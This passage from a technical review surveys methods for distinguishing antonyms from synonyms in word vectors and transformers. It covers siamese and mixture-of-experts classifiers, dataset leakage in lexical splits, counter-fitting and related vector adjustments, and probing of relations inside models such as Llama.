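Etcheverry and Wonsever's system, Parasiam, uses a network F in a different way. Suppose F were trained to give opposites the same output. Then F(*hot*) = F(*cold*) and F(*cold*) = F(*scorching*), so F(*hot*) = F(*scorching*), and the program would label two synonyms as opposites. Parasiam avoids this by applying the network once to one word and twice to the other, so that opposites x and y satisfy

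F(x) = F(F(y))

F(*hot*) and F(*scorching*) both match F(F(*cold*)), so they match each other, which is how the system recognises synonyms. Etcheverry and Wonsever trained F first on synonyms and then on opposites, giving each pair of opposites in both orders. With fastText vectors, the F1 score averaged 0.865. An ordinary network that received the two vectors side by side scored 0.70, hardly better than labelling every pair as opposites.

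### A mixture of experts

Parasiam uses the same network for every pair, although the dimension of opposition varies. In *A Mixture-of-Experts Model for Antonym-Synonym Discrimination*, Xie and Zeng (2021) instead trained 128 or 256 small classifiers, called experts, together with a gate that weights the experts differently for each pair. The system, MoE-ASD, works in five steps.

1. Each expert reduces both 300-number word vectors to four numbers, using weights of its own.
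2. It adds the two short vectors and also takes their absolute difference and their cosine. A further number records whether the words differ only by a negative prefix such as *un-*.
3. A small network turns these ten numbers into a score for antonymy.
4. The gate adds the two original word vectors and calculates from the sum a weight for each expert. The weights are positive and add up to 1.
5. The weighted average of the experts' scores gives the probability that the words are antonyms.

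Every step gives the same result whichever word comes first. The sum in the fourth step also suits opposites particularly well because, in the attribute model, adding *hot* and *cold* cancels the attribute on which they differ and keeps those they share. The gate can therefore choose an expert by subject.

When Xie and Zeng tried between 2 and 256 numbers per word in the first step, four worked best for adjectives, nouns and verbs alike. They take this as support for the view that opposites differ on only a few dimensions. The result fits that view for each individual contrast, but 256 experts with four numbers each make 1,024 combinations of coordinates, so opposition in general may involve much of the space. The prefix contributed little to the system's success. Without it, the F1 for adjectives fell only from 0.892 to 0.886.

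### Memorised words and the lexical split

The standard split assigns the dataset's pairs at random, so a test pair can contain words that also appear in training pairs. Xie and Zeng therefore created a lexical split, in which the test and training sets share no words. The table gives F1 scores averaged over adjectives, nouns and verbs. The systems relied on fastText vectors, except for AntSynNET, which also uses sentences. Ali, Hu and colleagues (2024) presented ICE-NET in *Antonym vs Synonym Distinction using InterlaCed Encoder NETworks (ICE-NET)*.

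| System | Standard split | Lexical split |
|---|---|---|
| AntSynNET (2017) | 0.786 | – |
| Parasiam (2019) | 0.865 | 0.745 |
| MoE-ASD (2021) | 0.890 | 0.779 |
| ICE-NET (2024) | 0.902 | 0.789 |

Scores are higher with vectors whose training included a thesaurus, but those cannot show what text alone provides.

All three systems tested on both splits lose 11 or 12 points when the words are new. The lexical split also has 18% fewer training pairs, which could account for some of the loss but probably not most of it, because the nouns lost only 6% of their training pairs and ICE-NET's score for them still fell from 0.883 to 0.793.

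A better explanation is that the classifiers partly memorise words. For nouns, the first step of MoE-ASD alone has about 307,000 weights, while the standard training set has 2,836 pairs. Ali and colleagues tested ICE-NET on the standard split after replacing the word vectors with random numbers, which contain nothing about meaning but still let a program recognise a word it has seen before. Its precision was 0.66 for adjectives and 0.78 for both verbs and nouns, where guessing would give 0.50.

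Church, Cai and Bian (2022), in *Training on Lexical Resources*, showed how much that recognition helps. Of 398 adjective pairs set aside for tuning, 99 also appeared in the training set with the words reversed. Another 80 were connected through a third word. If the training set lists both *innocent* and *harmless* as opposites of *harmful*, then *innocent* and *harmless* are probably synonyms. More generally, two words connected by a chain of training pairs are probably opposites if the chain has an odd number of antonym links, and synonyms if it has an even number. This rule, which uses no vectors, applied to 61% of the test pairs and was right for about 91% of those. With guesses for the other pairs, its overall accuracy would be about 75%.

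Church and colleagues conclude that work based on this dataset "may need to be retracted". They show that a program could exploit these chains, but not how much each system does. They also tested MoE-ASD on pairs from an 1898 thesaurus, where the chain rule applied to most pairs and was right for 95% of them. MoE-ASD scored only 0.66, so it evidently didn't use most of the information in the chains. ICE-NET, by contrast, uses such chains by design. It treats words that share a probable opposite as probable synonyms and blends their vectors. Without this step, its average F1 on the standard split was 0.855.

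Church and colleagues also trained MoE-ASD on one word class and tested it on another, for instance training on adjectives and testing on verbs. Accuracy fell from 0.86–0.90 to 0.58–0.69. The test is harsh because the dimensions that matter for adjectives may not matter for verbs, but it shows that the classifiers had not learned a general rule for opposition.

The lexical split removes the chains, since no training pair contains a test word. On adjectives, MoE-ASD still had a precision and a recall of 0.81, so it classified about four in five pairs of unfamiliar words correctly. Labelled pairs had taught it which kinds of difference to look for, but its only information about each new word was the word's vector and, in a few cases, its prefix. This is good evidence that vectors trained on text contain much of the information that separates opposites from synonyms. It doesn't show whether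 a program could find that information without labels from a dictionary.

### Clusters of difference vectors

Luisto's study bears on that question because part of its method uses no labels. For each word pair, Luisto subtracted one vector from the other, then applied UMAP to the results. UMAP is a program that arranges points on a plane so that those close together in the original space stay close. Opposites and synonyms formed separate bands in a swirl. The pattern was clearest when the data also included random pairs made from the same words.

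Luisto turned this into a classifier by grouping the points on the plane and giving each group the most common label among its training pairs. Test pairs then took the label of their group. As an alternative, Luisto trained a small neural network on the points' positions. The table shows the accuracy of such a network when given the difference vectors directly and when given positions on the plane. BERT is a transformer that Google released in 2018, and the table uses its fixed starting vectors. The last two rows show commercial models that OpenAI released in 2024 to convert any text into a vector.

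| Vectors | Direct, standard split | Direct, lexical split | On the plane, lexical split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| GloVe | 0.82 | 0.64 | 0.85 |
| BERT | 0.84 | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| text-embedding-3-small | 0.88 | 0.80 | 0.93 |
| text-embedding-3-large | 0.91 | 0.85 | 0.97 |

The highest figure, 0.966 before rounding, cannot be compared directly with ICE-NET's 0.789, because one is an accuracy and the other an F1. More importantly, UMAP arranges all the test pairs at once, together with the training pairs. If the test pairs form two clumps, a few labelled examples in each are enough to classify the rest. A program given a single new pair has no clumps to use. Luisto makes this point too, and does not claim that the results are directly comparable with those of ordinary classifiers. ICE-NET is a partial exception among ordinary classifiers, because it too uses the unlabelled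 test pairs when building its network of probable synonyms.

The two columns of direct results do not have this problem. When the words are new, accuracy falls by 16 points with Word2Vec but by only 6 with the larger OpenAI model. The newer vectors therefore seem to represent opposition in a way that carries over better to new words. However, the OpenAI models are proprietary, so outsiders cannot check whether their training included lists of antonyms.

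Luisto also has no explanation for the swirl. For most of the models, it vanished with other projection methods or when UMAP compared the differences by angle instead of distance, so it may be an accident of one setting. Luisto argues that it isn't, because the swirl recurred in very different models. This is reasonable, but it doesn't explain why opposites and synonyms separate.

### Several senses and unrelated words

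Many of the remaining errors come from words with more than one meaning. In 2019 Ali and colleagues built Distiller, which converts each word vector into two new ones, one for finding synonyms and one for antonyms. They examined 50 of its errors and attributed 76% to multiple senses. For example, the dataset lists *frog* and *English* as antonyms because *frog* can be an insult for a French person, but the vector for *frog* lies near those of other amphibians. Common words have more senses, which may be why Distiller did worse on them. Its F1 was 0.914 for the rarest tenth of adjective pairs and 0.820 for the most common tenth.

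The task also makes detection look easier than it is, because every pair in the dataset is either synonymous or opposed. Parasiam labels a pair as opposites if the distance between its outputs is below 2.0. The distance was 0.80 for *cold* and *hot*, but only 0.48 for *cold* and *day*. Etcheverry and Wonsever suggest that the system had learned a broader relation than antonymy, since days tend to be warmer than nights.

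Adding a third category helps to some extent. Distiller's developers retrained its classifier with random word pairs as the third category, and the F1 stayed between 0.78 and 0.82. But random pairs are easier to recognise than associated words like *cold* and *day*. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* describes a Turkish classifier with a harder third category, words of the same kind, such as *cat* and *dog*. The classifier is meant to remove antonyms from lists of candidate synonyms, since cosine similarity would not exclude them.

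## Changing the vectors so that antonyms move apart

A classifier can separate antonyms from synonyms, but every program that compares words by cosine similarity would then need the classifier too. Several research groups have instead changed the vectors so that *hot* has a low cosine with *cold* and a high one with *scorching*. Most take the necessary knowledge from a dictionary or thesaurus and add it during or after training.

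### Adding word pairs during training

Skip-gram training raises the product of two vectors for words that occur near each other and lowers it for random pairs. Ono, Miwa and Sasaki (2015), in *Word Embedding-based Antonym Detection using Thesauri and Distributional Information*, added synonyms as further pairs to raise and antonyms as further pairs to lower. Their training tries to increase

β · [ Σ log σ(w · s + b) + α · Σ log σ(−(w · a + b)) ] + skip-gram sum

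The first sum covers every word w and each of its synonyms s, and it grows as their vectors become more similar. The second covers each antonym a and grows as the vectors become less similar. The number b, which the program learns for each word, shifts the score up or down. The skip-gram sum is the usual one for text. Ono and colleagues set α to 3.2 because their thesauri list fewer antonyms than synonyms. They set β to 100, which keeps the much larger number of pairs in the text from outweighing the thesaurus pairs.

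They tested the vectors on 950 questions from the same graduate admissions material that Mohammad and colleagues used, choosing as each answer the candidate least similar to the given word. In the table, precision is the proportion of attempted questions answered correctly, and recall is the proportion of all questions answered correctly.

| Source of knowledge | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
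| Text only | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| Looking up the answer in the thesauri | 0.98 | 0.45 | 0.62 |
| Vectors trained on the thesauri only | 0.90 | 0.72 | 0.80 |
| Vectors trained on both | 0.90 | 0.88 | 0.89 |

The vectors trained only on text scored far below the 0.20 expected from guessing, because the test rewards low similarity and a word's opposite is usually more similar to it than the wrong answers are. The low score therefore doesn't mean that the vectors contain nothing about opposites.

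Pham, Lazaridou and Baroni (2015), in *A Multitask Objective to Inject Lexical Contrast into Distributional Semantics*, used a gentler rule. Each time the program meets a word w in the text, it adds a penalty for every combination of a synonym s and an antonym a that WordNet lists for w:

max(0, Δ − cos(w, s) + cos(w, a))

The penalty is zero once the synonym is closer than the antonym by at least the margin Δ. In the invented table of counts, *hot* had a cosine of 0.55 with *scorching* and 0.89 with *cold*, so a margin of 0.2 would give a penalty of 0.54. The penalty depends only on the difference between the two cosines, so *cold* can stay fairly close to *hot* as long as *scorching* is closer by that margin.

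Pham and colleagues tested the new vectors on 626 pairs of adjectives. They measured the AUC, the probability that a random pair of synonyms has a higher cosine than a random pair of antonyms, which would be 0.5 by guessing. The AUC rose from 0.62 to 0.78. In a plot of adjectives for size and weight, ordinary skip-gram vectors placed *narrow* near *wide* and *light* near *heavy*. The new vectors placed words like *big*, *long* and *heavy* in one group and *little*, *short* and *light* in another, while *wide* and *broad* stayed close together.

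This arrangement made it easier to calculate an adjective's antonym. Pham and colleagues looked for a single matrix that would act like the word *not*, turning the vector of *good* into that of *bad*. On pairs not used to fit the matrix, it found the right antonym among 10,000 adjectives 27% of the time with these vectors, compared with 2% with ordinary ones. The matrix hardly changed ordinary vectors, so the word nearest to "not good" was usually *good*. However, the test pairs and the antonyms used to train the vectors both came from WordNet, so the 27% may partly reflect pairs that training had already pushed apart.

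### Weighting contexts by lexical contrast

Nguyen, Schulte im Walde and Vu (2016), in *Integrating Distributional Lexical Contrast into Word Embeddings for Antonym-Synonym Distinction*, used a dictionary to decide which contexts matter. For a word w and a context f, they calculated

weight(w, f) = average similarity of w to its synonyms that occur with f − average similarity of w's antonyms to their own synonyms that occur with f

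In their example, *formal*, the word *conception* gets a high weight because it occurs with *formal* and its synonyms but not with *informal*. *Rumor* gets a negative weight because it occurs only with *informal* and its synonyms, and *issue* gets a weight near zero because it occurs with all of them. In the invented counts for *hot* and *cold*, a similar rule would give *oven* and *ice* large weights of opposite sign and *water* a weight near zero. Choosing those columns requires knowledge from the dictionary.

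Nguyen and colleagues ranked pairs of synonyms and antonyms by cosine similarity and measured how consistently the synonyms came first. With the new weights, the average precision for synonyms rose from 0.56 to 0.75 for adjectives, from 0.62 to 0.71 for verbs and from 0.60 to 0.66 for nouns. Compressing the vectors gave similar results of 0.76, 0.70 and 0.66. The improvement for nouns was statistically significant only with compression.

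These figures are for vectors of weighted counts. Nguyen and colleagues also added a version of the contrast to skip-gram training and called the resulting vectors dLCE. For each context of a word, training favours similarity to synonyms that share the context over similarity to antonyms that do. The AUC rose from 0.64 to 0.90 for adjectives and from 0.65 to 0.81 for verbs, but only from 0.66 to 0.72 for nouns.

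### Adjusting finished vectors

Training new vectors requires a large collection of text. Counter-fitting, which Mrkšić, Ó Séaghdha and colleagues (2016) introduced in *Counter-fitting Word Vectors to Linguistic Constraints*, needs only finished vectors and lists of synonyms and antonyms, and takes less than two minutes on a laptop. It tries to reduce the sum of three penalties:

- For each pair of antonyms, the penalty is their cosine, or zero if the cosine is negative.
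- For each pair of synonyms, the penalty is 1 minus their cosine.
- For each word and each of its close neighbours in the original space (those with a cosine of at least 0.8), the penalty is the amount by which their cosine has fallen, or zero if it has risen.

As an invented example of one update, suppose that all vectors have length 1 and lie in a plane, with *hot* at 0°, *warm* at 10°, *cold* at 50° and *scorching* at −60°. The lists contain *hot* and *cold* as antonyms and *hot* and *scorching* as synonyms. To reduce a penalty that depends on the cosine of the angle between two vectors, the program turns each vector in proportion to the sine of that angle, here by 10° times the sine. The antonym penalty turns *hot* 7.7° away from *cold*, and the synonym penalty turns it 8.7° towards *scorching*. Both turns are in the same direction, so *hot* ends up at about −16°. *Cold* moves to 58°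 and *scorching* to −51°.

| Cosine of *hot* with | Before | After one update |
|---|---|---|
| cold | 0.64 | 0.28 |
| scorching | 0.50 | 0.82 |
| warm | 0.98 | 0.90 |

*Warm* is on neither list, so it has stayed at 10° while *hot* moved away. The third penalty was zero at first because no cosine had fallen yet. In the next update, it pulls *hot* and *warm* back towards each other, so *warm* begins to follow *hot*. The program repeats these updates until the penalties balance.

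Before counter-fitting, the five nearest neighbours of *expensive* in GloVe were *pricey*, *cheaper*, *costly*, *overpriced* and *inexpensive*. Afterwards, they were *costly*, *pricy*, *overpriced*, *pricey* and *afford*.

*Semantic Specialisation of Distributional Word Vector Spaces using Monolingual and Cross-Lingual Constraints* (Mrkšić, Vulić and colleagues, 2017) describes Attract-Repel, a successor to counter-fitting that replaces fixed targets with comparisons. It processes synonym and antonym pairs in small batches. It pulls synonyms together until they are closer to each other than to any other word in the batch by a set margin, and pushes antonyms apart until no other word in the batch is further from either. A last term pulls every vector towards its original position. Counter-fitting stops pushing antonyms apart once their vectors are at right angles, like those of unrelated words,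 but Attract-Repel can push them further.

### What the gains measure

The usual test for these methods is SimLex-999, a list of 999 word pairs that people rated for similarity. The raters were told to ignore association, so *book* and *read* have a low rating. The score is the rank correlation between the ratings and the cosines of the word vectors.

| Method | Original vectors | Changed vectors |
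|---|---|---|
| Pham and colleagues | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| dLCE | 0.38 | 0.59 |
| Counter-fitting | 0.41 | 0.58 |
| Attract-Repel | 0.32 | 0.65 |

All the gains are large, but the rows are not strictly comparable because the groups started from different vectors and the Attract-Repel figures use a newer set of ratings. With counter-fitting, WordNet antonyms alone raised the score from 0.41 to 0.52, while a list of paraphrases raised it to 0.46. With Attract-Repel, synonyms contributed more than antonyms, perhaps because its English lists had 640,000 synonym pairs and only 5,000 antonym pairs.

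SimLex counts opposites as dissimilar. Its raters gave low similarity ratings to *north* and *south* and to *sunrise* and *sunset*, though the words in each pair share most of their meaning. A higher score on SimLex therefore shows that the cosines fit this notion of similarity better. It doesn't necessarily show that the original vectors misrepresented how the words are used.

Much of the gain also comes from the lists themselves. In the Attract-Repel study, Mrkšić and colleagues repeated the procedure with random starting vectors, which contain nothing learned from text. The random vectors' English score rose from 0.01 to 0.54, while the score of Word2Vec vectors trained on Wikipedia rose from 0.32 to 0.61 with the same lists. When they added translation pairs from other languages, both sets reached 0.66, so starting with vectors learned from text no longer gave any advantage. The starting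 vectors mattered more in other languages. In Italian, without translation pairs, the random vectors reached 0.29 and the Wikipedia vectors 0.53.

The same problem affects the highest scores on the antonym-synonym classification task. On the lexical split, ICE-NET's average F1 was 0.789 with fastText vectors and 0.886 with dLCE vectors, and Parasiam and MoE-ASD also gained about ten points. But the lexical split doesn't keep test words out of the dictionary pairs used to train the dLCE vectors. Nguyen and colleagues took 363,309 synonym pairs and 38,423 antonym pairs from WordNet and Wordnik, which are also the two sources of the test pairs. So training had probably already moved many of the test pairs together or apart.

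Xie and Zeng warn that this "may lead to severe overfitting", and the scores fit their concern. On the standard split, Ali and colleagues found that dLCE vectors raised ICE-NET's average F1 by only about 3.5 points. The vectors helped far more on the lexical split, where the classifier cannot memorise the test words but the vectors may already reflect the answers. But the standard split left less room for improvement, so this comparison alone doesn't prove that the vectors leaked answers. Still, the score of 0.886 is not good evidence that a program can recognise antonyms that were not supplied to it.

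### Words missing from the dictionary

Pham and colleagues tested this by retraining their vectors after removing every test word from the WordNet lists. The AUC was 0.66, compared with 0.62 for ordinary vectors and 0.78 with the full lists. They conclude that the contrast spreads to other words. If so, it spreads weakly, because only a quarter of the gain remained, and with 626 pairs some of that could be chance.

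The counter-fitting study offers less direct evidence. Mrkšić and colleagues examined 17 word pairs that one set of vectors had ranked very differently from human raters. Counter-fitting corrected eight of them. Three of the eight were opposites (*sunset* and *sunrise*, *south* and *north*, and *go* and *come*), and all three were on its lists. The other five were not on the lists, but they were pairs like *cat* and *lion* or *happiness* and *luck*, and none were opposites. Counter-fitting did not correct *groom* and *bride*.

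Ono and colleagues' thesaurus-only model left about a fifth of the questions unanswered because of missing words, while their model that also used text answered nearly all of them without losing precision. These results look more encouraging, but the missing word may often have been one of the wrong answer choices, in which case the opposition still came from the thesaurus.

A better way to adjust the vectors of unlisted words is to learn a general rule from the listed ones. In *Post-Specialisation*, Vulić, Glavaš and colleagues (2018) adjusted the vectors of listed words, learned a function that maps the old vectors to the new ones, and applied it to the rest of the vocabulary. They report improvements in three languages. How well such a function works for an unlisted word depends on the information already in that word's original vector, as with the contrasting map of Samenko and colleagues.

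### Effects on other uses

Pushing *hot* away from *cold* adds information to the vectors but also removes some. Before counter-fitting, the nearest neighbours of *east* in GloVe were *west*, *north*, *south*, *southeast* and *northeast*. Afterwards, the only neighbours shown were *eastward*, *eastern* and *easterly*. This change helps a program that looks for synonyms but not one that looks for compass directions.

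Moving antonyms apart can damage the rest of the vector space, and how much depends on the method. Pham and colleagues checked their vectors on MEN, a test of how related words are, and the correlation with human ratings rose from 0.73 to 0.74. Only 57 of the 751 words in MEN are adjectives, so the test probably contains few opposites and would barely measure their separation, but it does show that the rest of the space was preserved. When they imitated an earlier method that makes a word's antonyms the most distant words from it, the correlation on a relatedness test fell by 25%.

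The counter-fitting study also tested its vectors in a program that tracks what a customer wants from a restaurant booking system. The program needs to recognise *pricey* as another word for *expensive*, but not *cheaper*. It scored 72.5 with a list of alternative wordings drawn from GloVe and 73.4 with counter-fitted vectors. For tourist information, the score rose from 60.9 to 62.8. These gains are much smaller than those on SimLex, even though the researchers adapted the vectors to the task by treating all possible answers to the same question as antonyms, such as *Chinese* and *Indian* for type of food. Separating such words can be useful even though they are not opposites in the ordinary sense.

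### Coreference chains

Some researchers have tried to separate opposites without a dictionary by changing what counts as a context. *Using Mined Coreference Chains as a Resource for a Semantic Task* (Adel and Schütze, 2014) uses coreference chains, lists of expressions that refer to the same person or thing in a text. A reporter might call someone *the minister*, *she* and *the former lawyer*, but is unlikely to call the same person both *winner* and *loser* of the same race, so opposite nouns should seldom share a chain.

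Adel and Schütze extracted 3.1 million coreference chains from news reports and trained Word2Vec on them as if each chain were a sentence. With ordinary text, the nearest neighbour of *woman* was *man*, and *his* had *her* among its five nearest. With chains, the neighbours of *woman* included *girl* and the name *Betsy*, while those of *his* included *he*, *him* and *himself*. Gender affected closeness much more with chains than with ordinary text. Some of this effect may come from the software rather than the text, since programs that find coreference chains usually check whether two expressions agree in gender.

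They then trained a classifier to decide whether a word's neighbour was its antonym, using antonyms from the Merriam-Webster dictionary as labels. For nouns, adding the chain-based vectors to the ordinary ones raised the F1 from 0.60 to 0.69. Half of the full dataset consisted of antonyms, so the baseline is again about 0.67, only slightly below the higher score. The precision of 0.79 is better evidence that the classifier had learned something. For all word classes together, the chains raised the F1 from 0.63 to 0.66 on the test data but lowered it from 0.74 to 0.72 on the tuning data. The chains work less well for adjectives because adjectives describe things rather than refer to them. One chain contained "bright sides, but also difficult and dark ones", which places *bright* and *dark* together just as ordinary text does.

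### Symmetric patterns

Schwartz, Reichart and Rappoport (2015), in *Symmetric Pattern Based Word Embeddings for Improved Word Similarity Prediction*, counted only words that occur together in certain phrases. Their program searches a text for patterns in which two words can often swap places. "X and Y" qualifies because people write both "cats and dogs" and "dogs and cats". "X of Y" does not, because people write "point of view" but not "view of point". The program found eleven such patterns, including "X or Y", "X as well as Y", "from X to Y" and "either X or Y".

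Each word's vector records how strongly it is associated with every other word in these patterns. At first, these vectors also place opposites close together. Lin and colleagues had linked two of the patterns, "from X to Y" and "either X or Y", to antonymy, so Schwartz and colleagues made a separate table for those two and subtracted a multiple of it from the table for the other nine.

Subtraction moves antonyms apart because of the other words in the table. Suppose *small* often appears in "small and tiny" and *big* in "from tiny to big". *Small* then gets a positive number in the *tiny* column and *big* gets a negative one. The product of these two numbers is negative, which lowers the cosine between *small* and *big*.

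The resulting vectors scored 0.517 on SimLex, compared with 0.462 for Word2Vec. On verbs they scored 0.578, while the other models tested scored between 0.163 and 0.376. Averaging in the Word2Vec similarities raised the overall score to 0.563, close to the 0.58 that counter-fitting reached with tens of thousands of dictionary pairs. The only outside knowledge about opposites was the choice of two phrases, so these scores are better evidence that text itself contains a usable signal of opposition than the scores of the dictionary methods are.

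The method depends on phrases in which most words rarely appear. An average vector had only about 300 non-zero entries out of 250,000, so Schwartz and colleagues blended each vector with those of its neighbours, which raised the number to about 14,000. They also made the subtraction optional, since it doesn't suit every task. A program that sorts adjectives into classes should keep *big* near *small* because both describe size, but a search for "tall buildings" should not return short ones.

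### Word pairs from a language model

Language models can now supply the word pairs that earlier methods took from dictionaries. *A Hybrid Protocol for Large-Scale Semantic Dataset Generation in Low-Resource Languages* describes counter-fitting as a remedy for the closeness of antonyms but criticizes its dependence on existing lists, which are scarce for languages such as Turkish. The researchers therefore used fastText to sort about 110,000 Turkish terms into 13,000 groups. They expected antonyms to fall into the same groups as synonyms, so the closeness of opposites helped them find candidate pairs. Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash then labelled the relations within each group and added pairs of its own.

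This cost about $65 and, together with a synonym dictionary, produced 843,000 pairs. About 88,000 were antonyms, more than twice as many as Nguyen and colleagues had collected for English. The developers used the pairs to train a transformer that converts terms into vectors, pulling synonyms together and pushing antonyms apart. Given a term, it returned the correct synonym first 90% of the time. Pushing apart words of the same kind, such as *cat* and *dog*, made the results worse.

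Gemini generated 98% of the pairs, so the 90% largely measures agreement with Gemini's judgements. The test results also don't include how often the model mistakenly returned an antonym. Gemini's training data presumably includes dictionaries and thesauri, so the generated pairs may still draw on lists that people compiled by hand.

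## Opposites inside pretrained transformers

A transformer changes each word's vector layer by layer according to the rest of the text, so it can process *hot* and *cold* together when both are present. Its basic training is still to predict words from their contexts. Masked models such as BERT predict a hidden word from the text on both sides, while causal models such as Meta's Llama predict each word from the text before it.

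Both kinds end with the same calculation. The network turns the context X into a vector h(X), and every word v in the vocabulary has an output vector e_v. The probability of v is

P(v | X) = exp(e_v · h(X)) / Σ exp(e_u · h(X))

where the sum covers all words u. The sum is the same for every word, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [ P(hot | X) / P(cold | X) ] = (e_hot − e_cold) · h(X)

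After "The water in the pool was", both words are plausible, so the right-hand side must be near zero. It must be large after "She blew on the soup because it was", since *hot* is far more likely there. This is Word2Vec's equation with a whole context in place of a single neighbouring word.

### Prediction and the distance between opposites

Wang (2026), in *Learning Representations through Token Prediction*, proves that the distance between two words' output vectors depends on how much their contexts differ. Wang measures that difference with the squared Hellinger distance:

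H² = 1 − Σ √( P(X | hot) · P(X | cold) )

The sum covers all contexts X. H² is 0 if both words occur in the same contexts equally often, and 1 if they share no contexts. If each neighbour in the invented counts for *hot*, *cold* and *scorching* stood for a whole context, H² would be 0.17 for *hot* and *cold* but 0.37 for *hot* and *scorching*, so the opposites would again be closer than the near-synonyms.

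If prediction is perfect, words with identical contexts receive identical vectors, and the vectors of words with very different contexts must stay apart. The guarantee is weaker for rare words. Its error term is √(ε/p), where ε is the model's average prediction error and p is the frequency of the rarer word, so a word a hundred times rarer has an error term ten times as large. The theorem also assumes unlimited text. In a simulated language with 16 groups of words, Wang found a rank correlation of 0.79 between how far apart the groups' vectors were and how much their contexts differed.

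Longer contexts should help to separate opposites. Suppose that *hot* and *cold* are equally common, and let q be the probability that the missing word in a context is *hot*, given that it is one of the two. The formula then becomes

H² = 1 − average of 2√( q(1 − q) )

If no context favours either word, q is always 0.5 and H² is 0. If every context favours one of the words with a probability of 0.9, H² is 0.40, and with a probability of 0.99 it is 0.80. Charles and Miller found that people could easily tell the contexts of direct antonyms apart, so a model that uses whole sentences may keep *hot* and *cold* further apart than one that counts single neighbours. But it may also separate synonyms such as *buy* and *purchase* for the same reason, because their contexts differ in formality.

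Training does not fully determine the cosines between output vectors either. Wang points out that one can transform all the output vectors and compensate in the context vectors without changing any prediction. Suppose *hot* has the output vector (3, 1) and *cold* has (3, −1), where the second coordinate represents temperature. Their cosine is 0.8. If we triple the second coordinate of every output vector and divide that of every context vector by three, the dot products between output and context vectors stay the same, and so do the predictions, but the cosine between *hot* and *cold* falls to 0.

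Zhao and Thrampoulidis (2025), in *On the Geometry of Semantics in Next-token Prediction*, examined which contrasts a model learns first. They describe a text as a table with a row for each word and a column for each context. Each cell records only whether the word ever follows that context. They trained a small model on sentences like "The organism that grows roots is ...", for which the strongest pattern in the table separated plants from animals, and the next mainly separated mammals from other animals. Their analysis predicts that a model learns the strongest patterns first. If that holds for ordinary text, a model should learn a contrast that affects many contexts, such as gender, earlier than one that affects few.

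Some of the similarity between opposites comes from their shared grammatical category rather than their meaning. *Implicit Geometry of Next-token Prediction* (2024) reports that in models trained on simple children's stories, word vectors tended to cluster by grammatical category. *Hot* and *cold* would therefore be somewhat similar just because both are adjectives, as would *hot* and *happy*.

### What attention adds

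Attention is the step in which a transformer passes information between the words of a text. The model computes a query vector for each word and a key vector for each word that can contribute to it. The larger the dot product of the query and a key, the more that key's word contributes to the first word's new vector. In "The soup was hot but the tea was cold", the vector for *cold* can therefore include information about *hot*.

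The query and the key each come from multiplying a word's current vector by a learned matrix. For current vectors x and y, their product therefore has the form

xᵀ M y

The ordinary product x · y is the special case in which M weights every coordinate equally. For the vectors (3, 1) and (3, −1), it is 9 − 1 = 8, which indicates similarity. A matrix that keeps only the second coordinate, temperature, gives −1 because the words have opposite values there. If training has produced a suitable matrix, a transformer can therefore compare two words on one dimension, which cosine similarity cannot do.

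Transformers also keep track of word order, so they can use constructions such as "from hot to cold", which Word2Vec and GloVe break up into separate pairs. In a causal model, a word's vector can depend only on that word and the words before it, so in "hot and cold water" the vector for *cold* can depend on *hot*, but not the reverse.

### Cosine similarity and probes in three models

*Do Language Models Encode Semantic Relations?* (Diera and Scherp, 2026) compares cosine similarity with probes, small classifiers trained on a model's vectors to test what can be decoded from them. It uses three causal models: Pythia-70M (70 million weights), GPT-2 (124 million) and Llama 3.1 8B (8 billion).

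Cosine similarity barely distinguished synonyms, antonyms and unrelated words. In Pythia, synonyms and antonyms differed modestly in the fixed starting vectors, but the difference disappeared in later layers. In GPT-2 and Llama, the cosines for all the groups became nearly identical, and only a slight difference returned in Llama's last layer. This can happen when all the vectors share a large component. For example, the vectors (10, 1) and (10, −1) have a cosine of 0.98 even though their second coordinates are opposite.

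For the probes, Diera and Scherp took 1,000 WordNet word pairs for each of four relations and added 1,000 unrelated pairs. They placed each pair in three neutral sentences, such as "The word hot relates to cold". At each layer, they averaged the vectors of all the words in the sentence and trained a linear classifier to predict the relation. No test word appeared in the training pairs. The table shows the accuracy at each model's best layer. Guessing would give 20%.

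| | Pythia-70M | GPT-2 | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antonyms | 68% | 73% | 98% |
| Synonyms | 49% | 54% | 74% |
| More general word | 54% | 56% | 75% |
| More specific word | 58% | 64% | 84% |
| Unrelated | 55% | 68% | 93% |

In all three models, antonyms were the easiest relation and synonyms the hardest. The best-layer scores are slightly too high, because the researchers chose the layer by its accuracy on the test pairs. Accuracy on antonyms averaged 91% across Llama's layers. The information was spread across layers, and the best layer varied by relation.

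No linear classifier can work on the difference between two word vectors, but Diera and Scherp's linear probe could succeed because it received an average taken after the model had processed both words together. If they had averaged the fixed starting vectors, the probe's score for a pair would have been the sum of a score for each word. The scores for *hot–cold* and *tall–short* would then have added up to the same total as those for *hot–short* and *tall–cold*, so the probe could not have accepted the first two pairs as antonyms and rejected the other two. To get all four right, it would have to use a comparison the transformer had already made.

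But the test did not require this, because its unrelated pairs were words like *dog* and *table* rather than mismatched opposites like *hot* and *short*. A probe could gain some accuracy by recognising the kind of word that has a familiar opposite. Keeping test words out of the training set stops the probe from memorising them, but it could still learn what such words have in common. WordNet also doesn't list any adjective as a more general or more specific version of another, so a probe that recognises an adjective pair can rule out two of the five answers.

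Another of Diera and Scherp's tests suggests that such clues matter. They reversed pairs like *dog* and *beagle*, so that the correct answer changed from "more specific" to "more general". Llama's accuracy on them fell from 89% to 65%. They interpret the drop as a bias in how models represent direction, but it would also happen if the probe relied partly on which words were present, whatever their order.

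The trained Llama probes' accuracy also depended on the wording of the sentence. Averaged over layers and relations, it fell from 72% to 47% on "A occurs with B" and to 55% on the bare word pair. The best layer still reached 92% on "A occurs with B" and 74% on the bare pair. Some layers evidently still held the information, but a probe trained on one set of sentences could not detect it equally well in every layer.

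### Removing the antonym features

Diera and Scherp then looked for the parts of Llama's vectors that the probe depended on. They used a sparse autoencoder, a second network that rewrote each vector as a combination of a few "features" from a stock of 32,768. For each relation, they selected the 256 features that a probe weighted most heavily. They removed these features from sentences containing that relation and, in a separate test, added them to sentences with unrelated words.

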